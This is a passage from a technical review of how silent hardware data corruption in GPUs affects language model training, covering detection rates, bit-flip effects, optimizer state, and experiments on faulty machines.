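| Zheng and colleagues | PEPPA-X | 37.5% |
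| Zheng and colleagues | Hardware tools | 30% |
| Lei and colleagues | A vendor's diagnostics | 25% (2 of 8) |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPU-Burn | 20% |

The percentages from Zheng and colleagues probably refer to the 40 defective GPUs that their diagnosis system, SDCHunter, had identified. If so, PEPPA-X detected 15 of them, the hardware tools detected 12, and GPU-Burn detected eight.

Lei and colleagues attribute most of the gap between their result and the 70% figure to earlier screening. Their eight machines had all passed strict stress tests before entering the cluster. Suppose a company starts with 100 defective GPUs and a diagnostic finds 70 of them. The same diagnostic will do much worse on the remaining 30, because it has already missed them once. It may still find a few whose faults come and go or have become worse.

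Screening can explain the gap only if the 70% figure includes chips that had not gone through the same tests, and Wan and colleagues don't specify which chips they counted. Their engineers ran EUD after a job had failed or shown abnormal results, so the faults in their sample may have been more severe, and severe faults are easier to reproduce. By contrast, most of the incidents Lei and colleagues detected caused no visible failure. The hardware may also have differed, since Lei and colleagues don't name the vendor whose diagnostics they tested.

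The sample is also small. Two detections among eight machines are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 3% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). The result is consistent with the 30% that Zheng and colleagues found but hard to reconcile with 70%.

All of these percentages are probably too high as estimates for defective chips in general, because they leave out any chip that every method misses. Engineers can count a chip as defective only after some method has exposed it.

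### Can memory be the source?

The two ByteDance teams disagree about memory as a source of silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues state that ECC protects CPU and GPU memory and that memory did not cause the silent corruption in their cases. Lei and colleagues, however, traced one incident to the memory fault described earlier, which ECC missed.

The evidence in the first study can't rule out such a fault. If the ECC circuits themselves have failed, as Lei and colleagues suspect, the error count will stay at zero while the data changes. The list of kernels can't rule it out either, because a number corrupted in memory first causes a wrong result in whichever kernel reads it next. Zheng and colleagues themselves mention the paths to and from memory as a possible source of faults in GPUs generally. Memory faults are probably a minority of cases, but a normal ECC reading does not exclude them.

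### Do the faults recur?

Every incident that Lei and colleagues confirmed was reproducible on the same GPU, although errors during training came seconds to days apart. Their detector, AEGIS, compares two computations of the same result, so it could also have caught a one-off error in a healthy chip. The absence of such errors among the 18 incidents is some evidence that they are uncommon, but the sample is small. If the incidents were independent, one-off errors could still make up as much as 15% of the total.

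Many earlier experiments modelled transient faults, where a single error occurs and the model has the rest of the run to recover. A defective GPU can keep corrupting the same operation until someone removes it, and the pattern of its errors may stay the same each time. Altenbernd and colleagues simulate intermittent faults and Tyagi and colleagues simulate permanent ones, so their experiments are closer to what ByteDance has observed.

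## What does one wrong number do inside a training step?

A wrong result from a defective chip may differ from the right one by less than 1% or by a factor of more than 10^38. Its effect on the model also depends on later calculations in the training step, which can shrink the error or spread it. The optimizer can retain part of the error for thousands of steps.

### Which bit is wrong

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for how flipping an exponent bit changes a bfloat16 number. If the eight exponent bits are numbered from 0 (the lowest) to 7 (the highest), changing bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and changing it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. This happens because bit j adds 2^j to the exponent code E, and the size of the number is proportional to 2^E. The rule fails only when the old or new code is reserved for special values,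 such as infinity.

Take a gradient of 2^−10, or about 0.00098. Its exponent code is 117, which is 01110101 in binary.

| Exponent bit | Correct value | Effect of a flip | Resulting gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | × 2^128 | 3.3 × 10^35 |
| 6 | 1 | ÷ 2^64 | 5.3 × 10^−23 |
| 5 | 1 | ÷ 2^32 | 2.3 × 10^−13 |
| 4 | 1 | ÷ 2^16 | 1.5 × 10^−8 |
| 3 | 0 | × 2^8 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | ÷ 2^4 | 0.00006 |
| 1 | 0 | × 2^2 | 0.0039 |
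| 0 | 1 | ÷ 2 | 0.00049 |

Five of the eight exponent-bit flips shrink the gradient, which does little damage because the step loses at most one small gradient out of millions. A flip that enlarges the gradient can make it outweigh all the other gradients. Flipping a fraction bit instead changes a number by at most half, as when 1 becomes 1.5, and flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by less than 1%.

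Every number smaller than 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit. Flipping that bit turns a number between 1 and 2 into infinity or NaN. It multiplies a number smaller than 1 by 2^128, the largest increase one flipped bit can cause, and most gradients are far below 1.

Xia and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying the loss by a power of two before the backward pass, which enlarged every gradient by the same factor, and then dividing the gradients by that factor before the update. With a factor of 2^15, the gradient in the example becomes 2^5. Its top exponent bit is then 1, so flipping that bit shrinks the gradient. They tried nine factors and ranked them by the damage the rule predicted and by the damage they measured. The two rankings agreed well for Qwen3-0.6B (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less well for Llama 3.2-1B (0.65, which could be chance).

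Tests on finished models also suggest that the top exponent bit is the dangerous one. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes flipping random bits in the weights and activations of running bfloat16 models. At an average of 0.15 flipped bits per trial, accuracy collapsed in one of 100 trials. One in 16 bits is a top exponent bit, so we would expect about 0.9 top-bit flips across the 100 trials. The single collapse is consistent with only top-bit flips being fatal at that rate, but one event is weak evidence.

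*Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators*, Yi He's 2023 University of Chicago dissertation, found that the risk in training is similarly concentrated in a few bits. It reports more than 2.9 million experiments, each of which flipped one bit in a simulated AI chip for a single clock cycle. The circuit elements that hold the upper two exponent bits made up 5.5% of the design's storage elements but caused 32% to 44% of the harmful outcomes, depending on the model. Circuit simulations in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* suggest that real defects may hit these bits less often than random flips do.

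### How the error spreads in the forward pass

Suppose a fault corrupts one activation in the matrix X just before a layer computes Y = XW. Each row of X belongs to one token, and every output for that token depends on all the numbers in its row. One wrong number therefore corrupts a whole row of Y and, in the backward pass, a whole row of the weight gradient dW.

Language models also contain normalization layers, which rescale each token's activations to a standard size. A common version divides them by their root mean square. Suppose a token has 1,000 activations, all equal to 1, and a fault changes one of them to a million. The root mean square rises from 1 to about 32,000. Dividing by it reduces the wrong number to about 32 and the other 999 from 1 to about 0.00003. This removes most of the error, but it also removes nearly everything else the model had computed about that token.

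*ReaLM* (2025) reports that in language models that were already trained, a single large error before a normalization layer drastically changed the other values. The parts of the model that fed into normalization were much less resilient to errors than the rest.

The original error can also persist after normalization. In most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum, and normalization acts only on the copy that enters the next layer. A large error in the sum stays there, so each later layer receives a distorted input.

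In attention, an error in the scores has a more limited effect. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to get scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1. The model then averages the values, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose four tokens have equal attention scores, so each gets a probability of 0.25. If a fault makes one score very large, that token gets a probability of 1 and the others get 0. If the fault makes the score very negative, that token gets 0 and the others get a third each. In both cases the output is still a weighted average of ordinary values, so its size looks normal even though the weights are wrong. The backward pass uses the same probabilities, so the gradients are also wrong.

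### Averaging and clipping

Averaging over the N model copies divides an error by N, which neutralizes some errors. If bit 3 flips in the example, the gradient becomes 0.25 instead of 0.00098. With 1,000 copies, the average is then off by about 0.00025, a quarter of the correct value. If the top bit flips, the average is still off by 3.3 × 10^32.

Gradient clipping limits the size of any error that remains in the gradients. The training program computes the gradient norm ‖G‖, the square root of the sum of all squared gradients. If the norm exceeds a threshold τ, usually 1, the program multiplies every gradient by τ/‖G‖.

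In a model with 60 million weights and a gradient norm of 1, the gradient for a single weight is typically about 0.00013. Suppose a fault changes one of these values to 10^10. Clipping the norm to 1 reduces the wrong value to about 1, which is still nearly 8,000 times the typical size, and divides all the correct values by about 10^10. The clipped gradient therefore retains almost none of the information from the data for that step.

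An even larger error can do less harm. The square of 3.3 × 10^35 is about 10^71, far above the largest number in the standard 32-bit format (about 3.4 × 10^38), so the computed norm is infinite. The program then multiplies every gradient by 1/∞, or 0. Altenbernd and colleagues saw this in their experiments. In data-parallel training, zeroing the gradients would waste every rank's work for that step. But if a gradient is infinite, multiplying it by 0 gives NaN.

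The optimizer still changes the weights when all gradients are zero, because m, the running average of past gradients, is not zero. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the weights move about 90% as far as in the previous step, in the same direction. One such step should do little harm. Altenbernd and colleagues leave open whether it could do more harm when the loss is very sensitive to the weights.

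Clipping did not prevent all damage on defective hardware. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, trained language models on 12 faulty machines at Amazon Web Services, with clipping at 1. At the highest learning rate they tried, training diverged on one machine and ended with a loss more than 0.5% too high on several others. Their explanation is that a single corrupted gradient can still change the direction of the whole update.

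The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. At a tenth of the high rate, the worst machine ended only 0.17% above the healthy one. At the high rate, it ended only 0.05% above when training resumed from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, after the warm-up phase, in which the program gradually raises the learning rate. This suggests that most of the damage occurred during warm-up.

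### What stays in the optimizer

AdamW limits the immediate effect of a bad gradient by dividing m, the running average of gradients, by √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients. Suppose one gradient g is so large that earlier gradients are negligible in both averages. At the common settings (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999), m becomes 0.1g and √v becomes about 0.032g. The weight therefore moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate, however large g is.

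The weight keeps moving in the wrong direction over later steps because m decays by only 10% per step, while √v decays by 0.05%. The moves add up to about 32 times the learning rate.

By then m has mostly recovered, but v is still too large, so correct gradients hardly move the weight. In the clipping example, where the bad gradient ends up at 1, √v is about 245 times its normal value. The error's contribution to v takes roughly 11,000 steps to shrink to v's normal level. One slow weight in 60 million makes no noticeable difference, though, so the harm depends mainly on how many weights an error affects.

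*SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the two averages with random gradients around 0.1 and one spike of 10 at step 30. The first average took about 50 steps to recover, and the second, v, had not recovered when the simulation ended at step 200. At β₂ = 0.999, about 84% of the spike's contribution to v would remain at that point.

Huang and colleagues studied gradient spikes that occur without a hardware fault and can be up to 1,000 times the usual gradient. When they set these spikes to zero while training a 60-million-weight model, its final perplexity improved. A spike caused by a fault would enter the averages in the same way.

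A lower β₂ makes v recover faster. At 0.95, a huge gradient would move the weight by a total of about six times the learning rate instead of 32 times. In line with this, Pei and colleagues found that the worst machine's excess loss rose from 0.17% at β₂ = 0.95 to 0.27% at 0.99 and 3.08% at 0.999. A high β₂ also made training less stable on the healthy machine, so v's slower recovery may not be the only cause.

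Without clipping, an error can stop learning. If g² overflows, v becomes infinite and stays infinite, because 0.999 × ∞ = ∞. Every later update is then zero because it is divided by an infinite number. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned clipping off in one run, training stalled completely.

In 2023, Yi He had already identified the optimizer's averages as a source of lasting damage. The experiments covered mostly image models and a translation model, with one fault in each training run. In 82% to 90% of the runs, the fault made no significant difference to final accuracy, and in most runs accuracy rose slightly, perhaps because a little noise can help a model generalize. The other 10% to 18% had harmful outcomes, including NaNs and infinities.

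One of the harmful outcomes was new to researchers. After a fault in the backward pass, accuracy fell slowly over 10 to 100 steps and then stayed low, while the loss looked normal throughout. This happened only when the fault had put very large numbers, about 10^9 to 10^19 in these experiments, into the optimizer's averages. Engineers later saw the same pattern in data centres and traced it to faulty hardware.

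In theory the averages return to normal, but this can take too long to be useful. In the dissertation's example, with a decay factor of 0.9999 and a wrong value of about 10^19, recovery could take millions of steps. Just falling to 1, which is still far above a normal squared gradient, would take about 440,000 steps. In the experiments, the affected models other than the translation model still had low accuracy after twice the usual training time. The translation model was a Transformer, the same general design as today's language models.

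Clipping the gradient norm to 1 would have kept such large numbers out of the averages if they came from the gradients, since no single gradient value can exceed the norm. But it doesn't protect against a fault in the optimizer's own arithmetic, which happens after clipping.

Some image models had a second kind of stored error. Their normalization layers keep a running average of the variance, which they use in testing and deployment but not in training. When a fault corrupted that average, test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed normal. Language models generally use normalization layers that store no such average.

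### Faults injected into language model training

Altenbernd and colleagues studied LLaMA-type models on a single GPU. Their software flipped a chosen bit in the input to a matrix-multiply instruction and restored it afterwards, so only the calculation was wrong. In the first experiment, they trained a model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps and injected faults in one step out of ten.

Flipping exponent bit 3 or 4 measurably raised the loss, and flipping exponent bit 5, 6 or 7 led to NaNs. Flipping the sign bit or a fraction bit had no noticeable effect.

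The next experiment tested the sign bit and the seven highest exponent bits separately in each of the model's 15 matrix-multiplication kernels, five in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. The final weights differed from those of the fault-free run in every case, but almost all the increases in loss followed faults in the backward pass. Those faults also raised the gradient norm, normally about 2, to between 100 and 10^19, and in some runs to infinity. The highest finite values are close to the point where their squares overflow the 32-bit format. Faults in one forward kernel raised attention scores as high as 3 × 10^20, yet the final loss stayed near normal.

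The damage depended strongly on how often the faults occurred. For one bit in one backward kernel, the final loss was 7.38 with faults at every step, 4.77 with faults in one step out of ten, and 4.33 with faults in one out of a hundred. At one in a thousand it was 4.30, the same as without faults. A fault lasting several steps in a row was also worse than a single-step fault, though nine faulty steps raised the loss only to 4.35.

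In longer runs of 10,000 steps, the researchers injected faults into the two backward kernels where faults did the most harm, about once every 100 steps and for one to five steps at a time. The final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 in the 60-million-weight model, from 3.25 to 3.37 in a 350-million-weight model, and from 3.26 to 3.34 in a 1.3-billion-weight model. The damaged models had about the same loss as fault-free models 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier in training, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average.

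Xia and colleagues examined where in a model a fault in the forward pass does lasting harm. They trained two models with about 130 million weights each and injected errors into one layer at a time. In 1% of steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers. They measured the largest rise in the loss during the run and the difference that remained at the last step.

These two measures ranked the error locations differently. Errors in the values, the later parts of the layer and the layer's final output made the loss jump, but most of the effect faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first, yet they left the largest difference at the end. The initial effect was probably small because softmax keeps the output at a normal size. Xia and colleagues argue that the wrong attention probabilities then alter later updates. Their measurements fit that explanation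 but don't trace the error through those updates. Location mattered much less in the backward pass, where errors in most places did similar harm.

The "final" difference was measured after only a short recovery period. The runs lasted about 800 and 950 steps, with eight or nine faulty steps spread at random, so the last faulty step would come about 100 steps before the end on average. The comparison between locations is still fair because the faults followed the same schedule in each. The pattern also held in one model when the researchers cut the fault rate to 0.1%, or about one faulty step in the whole run.

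Further tests on larger models injected errors at nearly every step. Corrupting ten numbers each time raised the final loss by 0.017 in Llama 3.2-1B and 0.023 in Qwen3-0.6B. Both runs broke down when 100,000 numbers were corrupted each time.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the backward pass do the most harm. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the weight gradients (dW) do little harm, while errors in the forward pass and in dX, the gradient that each layer passes back to the previous one, do much more. These results are compatible because the backward pass computes both dX and dW. The harmful kernels in the first study may have computed dX, though the study doesn't identify them.

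The experiments also differed in what they corrupted and how often.

| Study | What each fault changed | Processors | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi He | One bit in one circuit element | 8 | Once per run |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | A chosen bit in matrix-multiply inputs | 1 | Every step to 1 step in 1,000 |
| Xia and colleagues | Four random bits in each of 10 to 100,000 numbers | 6 in the tests on larger models | Nearly every step to 1 step in 1,000 |
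| Tyagi and colleagues | Error patterns from circuit simulations | 16 | Every step to 1 step in 1,000 |

Tyagi and colleagues attribute the resilience of weight gradients (dW) partly to averaging across ranks, which divided each error by 16 in their experiments and doesn't happen on a single GPU. But averaging doesn't explain why errors in dX do more damage, because those errors reach the weights through gradients that the ranks also average. A more likely reason is that an error in dW affects one layer, while an error in dX spreads to all the earlier ones. Averaging also protects against only some errors, since dividing by 16 makes a moderate error harmless but barely affects one that is 10^38 times too large.

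Two differences in method may explain why the studies also appear to disagree about the forward pass, which Altenbernd and colleagues found fairly robust. Xia and colleagues corrupted far more numbers at once, 100,000 in each faulty step. With four random flips per number, about 25,000 of them would have had a flipped top exponent bit. Xia and colleagues could also detect smaller effects, because they compared runs from the same starting point, and fault-free repeats differed by less than 0.0005 in final loss. Altenbernd and colleagues judged changes in loss against a variation of 0.006 between runs with different seeds, so they could have missed a difference ten times as large as the smallest one Xia and colleagues could detect.

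All three groups that injected repeated faults used fault rates far higher than those in a typical large job. The lowest rate in these experiments, one step in 1,000, is nearly seven times the rate Google confirmed for Gemini 2.5, one in 6,700. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their rates as stress tests. High rates are realistic, though, for a job that includes a badly defective chip, since some of ByteDance's faulty GPUs gave a wrong result every time they repeated a calculation.

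If each corruption in a typical job wasted 30 to 40 steps, as in the longer runs by Altenbernd and colleagues, then one corruption per 6,700 steps would waste roughly half a percent of the training. The actual share could be lower, because those runs targeted the most harmful kernels on a single GPU, with no other ranks to dilute the error. It could be higher if faults lasted longer than the one to five steps in the experiment.

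## Do undetected faults change what a finished model has learned?

A silent fault can change a model without changing its loss. The loss is an average over many predictions, so two models with the same loss can have different weights and give different answers to the same question. Researchers look for such changes by training the same model on faulty hardware and on healthy hardware, then comparing the results.

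A difference between a model trained with a fault and one trained without it does not prove that the fault did harm. Changing the random seed also changes a model's weights and answers, and developers don't consider that damage. A fault matters if it changes the model more than a new seed would, or if it makes the model worse.

### Fifteen defective machines

Ma and colleagues ran the most detailed tests on real faulty hardware. They obtained 15 defective nodes (servers with several AI chips each) from a cloud provider. All 15 had failed the provider's stress tests, which include a short training run with known correct results. Some had passed at first and failed only after a period of use in training.

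The researchers paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, with the same data and seed. The XLA compiler fixed the order of every operation. All the healthy nodes gave exactly the same results, so any difference on a faulty node came from its hardware.

To see how errors build up, the researchers compared the nodes at three levels. For single calculations, they checked the output of every attention and feed-forward block (the two main parts of a layer) and replaced the faulty node's numbers with the correct ones before the next block. For each training step, they let errors accumulate until the gradients were ready, compared the gradients, and then restored the correct weights. For a whole run, they let errors accumulate without correcting them.

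Twelve of the 15 nodes made errors in single calculations, at very different rates. On Node 11, 2.9% of the attention outputs in the forward pass were wrong. Node 15 made errors only in the backward pass, at a rate below one in 100 trillion. The errors came in bursts, and some were enormous. In one backward calculation on Node 9, the wrong numbers were off by nearly 10^13 times their correct size on average.

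The gradient as a whole changed much less. If g is the correct gradient and g′ is the one from the faulty node, the relative error is

‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖.

The largest value at any step was 5.1%, on Node 11, and 12 of the nodes never exceeded 2%.

All 15 nodes made errors in this experiment, including the three that had made none before. Ma and colleagues suspect that the constant corrections in the block-by-block experiment kept the chips from working at full load, which made errors rarer. Node 14, for instance, rarely erred in that experiment but had wrong gradients at every step in this one. The block-by-block figures therefore probably understate how often these nodes err in normal training.

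### The same loss, different weights

In the uncorrected runs, Ma and colleagues trained a model with about 8 billion weights on Wikipedia for 2,500 steps, or about 2.6 billion tokens. On all 15 faulty nodes, the loss curve matched the healthy node's, but the weights drifted away from the healthy node's. The researchers measured this parameter drift as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of weights.

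On Node 13, the drift was zero for the first 450 steps, so the node had made no errors that affected the weights. The drift then grew quickly. Most nodes drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors millions of times more often than others. If the errors themselves caused most of the drift, the nodes with the most frequent errors should have drifted fastest. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only starts the drift. The slightly different weights produce a slightly different gradient at the next step, and ordinary training then increases the difference.

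Experiments on healthy hardware support this explanation. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes training an image classifier twice with identical settings, except that one weight differed in its last bit. Accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, and the final models were substantially different. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which one weight was multiplied by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. In short training runs, the altered weight had much less effect than a new seed.

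The size of the drift is a poor guide to the quality of the model. In injection experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, the runs with a raised loss had drifted relatively far, but other runs drifted far and kept a normal loss. The researchers assume that the effect on the loss depends on which weights moved.

A small drift in the weights can also change many predictions. When Xia and colleagues corrupted ten numbers at nearly every step, the final weights of both Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B differed from those of the fault-free run by only 0.69%. Yet the most likely next token differed at 5.8% of positions for Llama and 6.9% for Qwen. Each model had been trained on only about 100 million tokens, so at many positions the top candidates were probably almost equally likely. The researchers do not report how often the predictions of two fault-free runs would differ.

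### Faults compared with a new seed

The best comparison between faults and seeds comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They trained the baseline on a healthy node with seed 42 and used the same seed on each faulty node. They then trained once more on a healthy node with seed 43, which changed the order of the training data. Finally, they counted the test questions that each model answered differently from the baseline.

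Of the 90 runs on faulty nodes, 28 gave the same answers as the baseline and two failed completely. The table covers the other 60.

| Task | Accuracy on healthy node (seeds 42 and 43) | Accuracy on faulty nodes | Answers changed by new seed | Answers changed by faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8%, 89.5% | 89.7–90.8% | 6.7% | 3.3–6.2% |
| MathQA | 37.2%, 38.8% | 34.5–38.6% | 56.8% | 32.3–42.2% |
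| OpenbookQA | 83.8%, 86.3% | 83.4–87.1% | 18.7% | 14.1–17.4% |
| ScienceQA | 84.2%, 87.9% | 84.3–88.3% | 14.6% | 2.5–21.5% |
| BoolQ | 90.1%, 90.3% | 89.9–90.8% | 5.3% | 2.7–4.1% |
| RACE | 87.5%, 87.6% | 87.1–88.1% | 10.0% | 6.4–7.0% |

On CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension, most of the affected nodes changed about 5 to 6% of the answers, slightly fewer than the new seed did. The shares were much higher on MathQA, which consists of math word problems. The model got only 37% of these right, so many of its answers were probably close to guesses, which a small change in the weights can flip. On Node 5, MathQA accuracy fell only from 37.22% to 37.19%, but 35% of the answers changed.

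Ma and colleagues conclude that faults changed no more answers than a new random seed did. Their full results support this on five of the six tasks. But on ScienceQA, six faulty nodes changed more answers than the new seed, with Node 9 changing 21.5% of answers and the seed 14.6%. This is only weak evidence that faults change more answers than seeds do, because the comparison uses a single new seed, and another might have changed 20%.

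The faults did not make the models consistently worse. All nine affected nodes scored higher than the baseline on ScienceQA, which suggests that the baseline run was somewhat unlucky. The affected nodes' average accuracy was between the results of the two healthy runs on four tasks, about a quarter of a point below both on MathQA, and slightly above both on BoolQ.

### The node that ruined two models

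Both complete failures occurred on Node 6. The loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, and the finished model got every test question wrong. Each CosmosQA question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer produced valid answers. The full results also list zero accuracy for Node 6 on RACE, a set of English exam questions, but the paper does not discuss it.

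Timing seems to have made the difference on CosmosQA. The loss also spiked on Nodes 4 and 7, but in the middle of training, and it recovered before the end. Both models reached 90.3% accuracy. Developers would notice at the first test that a model had zero accuracy, and could return to a checkpoint from before the spike, but they could more easily overlook a spike followed by a recovery.

The earlier measurements gave no sign that Node 6 was dangerous. Its gradient error in pretraining, the initial training from random weights, never exceeded 0.4%, and it produced normal models on the other four tasks. Node 11, which had the largest gradient error, produced normal models on all six. The size of a node's errors in one job therefore poorly predicts the harm it will do in another.

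### Unstable training and larger models

In their follow-up on 12 faulty machines, Pei and colleagues asked which training conditions make faults more harmful. Their standard model had 24 layers and a width of 2,304 (the number of activations per token), which implies roughly 1.5 billion weights. The harm grew with the learning rate and β₂. At moderate settings, some faulty machines ended with a slightly lower loss than the healthy one.

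The highest learning rate also gave the lowest loss on the healthy machine, so developers who tune their settings on healthy hardware might choose the rate at which a fault does the most damage.

The model's position in the loss landscape also matters. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights. In a sharp region, a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. Pei and colleagues trained a model on a healthy machine for 3,000 steps at β₂ = 0.99, then continued from that checkpoint on every machine up to step 6,000. Training stayed smooth on the healthy machine, but the loss spiked on many of the faulty ones. Five ended more than 0.5% above the healthy result, the worst by 1.2%. The researchers think the high β₂ had led the model into a sharp region.

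They also trained two larger models, each with roughly 5 billion weights. The final loss stayed within 0.13% of the healthy result on almost every machine, so size alone did not make faults more harmful. The exception was a machine that produced NaNs on the model with the widest layers (6,144), although it had made no errors on the standard model and trained the other large model normally. Training diverged after about 1,500 steps, even though the steps with NaNs were skipped. Wider layers may put more load on the chip, or they may produce more extreme numbers that a fault can turn into NaNs. A machine that seems sound in a test with a small model can therefore still cause a larger model's training to diverge.

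Pei and colleagues tried to limit the damage by capping any gradient whose square was more than 100 times v, the running average of the squared gradient. This cut the worst excess loss in the checkpoint experiment from 1.2% to 0.07%, but it did not stop the NaNs.

The researchers did not compare these results with a run that used a new seed. In an unstable setting, any small change might cause spikes, even without a fault. The study's healthy runs suggest this. At the highest learning rate, capping every gradient at 0.001 raised the final loss on the healthy machine by 0.1%, while a looser cap of 0.005 raised it by 1.6%. A looser cap should interfere less, so most of that 1.6% is probably ordinary variation between runs. If so, the 0.5% threshold for calling a machine significantly worse is too low in this setting. The NaNs are much harder to explain this way, because they kept appearing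 on the same machine under every cap the researchers tried.

### Thousands of runs with simulated defects

Defective machines are scarce, and researchers cannot choose which faults those machines have. Tyagi and colleagues therefore simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output that the chip's checks would miss. They then reproduced these patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 million or 355 million weights. Each run used 16 real H100s, one of which behaved as if it were defective.

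The researchers describe four ways in which a fault can affect training:

- **Spike and recover:** The fault occasionally causes a NaN. The training software skips that update, and the loss returns to normal.
- **Spike and degrade:** NaNs become so frequent that the software skips most updates, and the loss keeps rising.
- **Silent degradation:** The loss settles at a higher level without producing any NaNs.
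- **Gradual drift:** The loss looks normal while the weights move away from those of the fault-free run.

Tyagi and colleagues judged the finished models by perplexity, which was 28.54 for the smaller model without faults. Fault-free runs differed by up to 1%, so they counted a model as changed only if its perplexity differed by more than that. Between 57% and 76% of runs were unchanged, depending on the model and number format.

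These percentages depend heavily on the fault rates the researchers chose. Perplexity was indistinguishable from normal when errors occurred in at most one step in 100. Damage appeared only when they occurred in at least one step in 20, which is more than 300 times the rate Google confirmed for Gemini 2.5. Even with errors at every step, the median perplexity in the FP16 format was 28.58, almost exactly normal, but the worst 5% of those runs ended at 192 or higher.

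Faults that began earlier in training did more damage. Tyagi and colleagues attribute this to the model being more sensitive early in training, but a fault that starts earlier also has more steps in which to cause errors.

### Why the format that crashes most can be called the most resilient

Tyagi and colleagues rank the 8-bit format FP8 as the most resilient, followed by bfloat16 and then FP16, although FP8 runs crashed most often. The table gives the outcomes for the smaller model.

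| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed | Changed models among those that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% | 13% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% | 1% |

The ranking is based on how widely perplexity varied among the models that finished. FP8 is best by that measure, since only about one in 100 finished models had changed noticeably. Ranking the formats by how many runs produce a normal model reverses the order and puts FP16 first. A crash wastes time, but engineers know it has happened. A developer who worries most about a damaged model that looks normal would therefore prefer FP8, while one who mainly wants to avoid lost work would prefer FP16.

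Tyagi and colleagues attribute the crashes to the narrow range of numbers that low-precision formats can store, so a large error quickly becomes a NaN. This explanation fits FP8 but not bfloat16, which crashed more often than FP16 despite its much wider range. The bfloat16 crashes are probably more frequent because one flipped exponent bit can multiply a number by 2^128, compared with at most 2^16 in FP16.

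### Lower test scores despite a normal loss

Tyagi and colleagues also tested some of the larger models on two language tasks. In the Children's Book Test, a model fills in a word missing from a passage. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, it works out which noun a pronoun refers to. Models from the spike-and-degrade group did badly, as expected. Models from the spike-and-recover and gradual-drift groups also scored below the fault-free model on both tasks, even though their perplexity was close to normal. The researchers take this as confirmation that faults can damage what a model has learned without affecting its perplexity.

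The published results do not establish that undetected faults change what a finished model has learned. The researchers measured the normal variation in perplexity but report no such figure for the two language tasks, so a healthy model with a new seed might have scored just as low. They also do not report how many models they tested. The Winograd challenge has fewer than 300 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives a score a standard error of about three percentage points. Both groups scored lower on both tasks, which is a good reason to repeat the test with several fault-free seeds.

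### Do faults lead to a different optimum?

Ma and colleagues write that silent corruption "can lead models to converge to different optima". An optimum here is a set of weights where any small change would raise the loss. Tyagi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own experiments. Both studies show that faulty runs end with different weights, but different weights do not establish that the runs reached different optima.

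The pretraining runs by Ma and colleagues were too short to reach any optimum, and the models were still changing quickly when training stopped. The runs covered 2,500 steps of a schedule designed for 100,000, and the learning rate was rising for the first 2,000.

Different weights can also describe the same model. If two neurons in a layer swap places along with all their connections, many of the weights change but every output stays the same. Two models with different weights can also lie in the same broad valley of the loss landscape.

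A better test is to mix the two models and measure the loss along the way. For weights W₁ and W₂, the mixture is αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, where α goes from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest value of

L(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − αL(W₁) − (1 − α)L(W₂),

where L is the loss. Suppose both models have a loss of 3. If every mixture also has a loss of 3, the barrier is zero and the models probably share a valley. If the halfway mixture has a loss of 5, the barrier is at least 2 and a ridge separates them. Neither study of faulty hardware reports this measurement.

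Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured this on healthy hardware in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network for a while, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to create a barrier between the two final networks, but the same change later in training was not. The distance between the networks' weights correlated strongly with the barrier in some experiments but not in general, so measuring parameter drift cannot replace the barrier test.

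These results make the claim plausible for faults early in training, which is when the nodes in the pretraining experiment produced their errors. But any other small change at that stage could have the same effect, and neither valley is necessarily better than the other.

When the faults began may also explain why the two hardware studies had different results on drift. Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults and found almost no drift when errors occurred in at most one step in 200, but steadily growing drift when they occurred in at least one in 100. On the real faulty nodes, the error rate had little effect on drift. The simulated faults started at step 2,571 or later, when training may already have become less sensitive to small changes.

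The changed answers after fine-tuning are not good evidence of a different optimum either. Fine-tuned copies of one model often stay in the same loss valley but can still disagree on individual questions. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were far more stable than networks starting from random weights, although this varied by task, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

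### How far the results apply to large training runs

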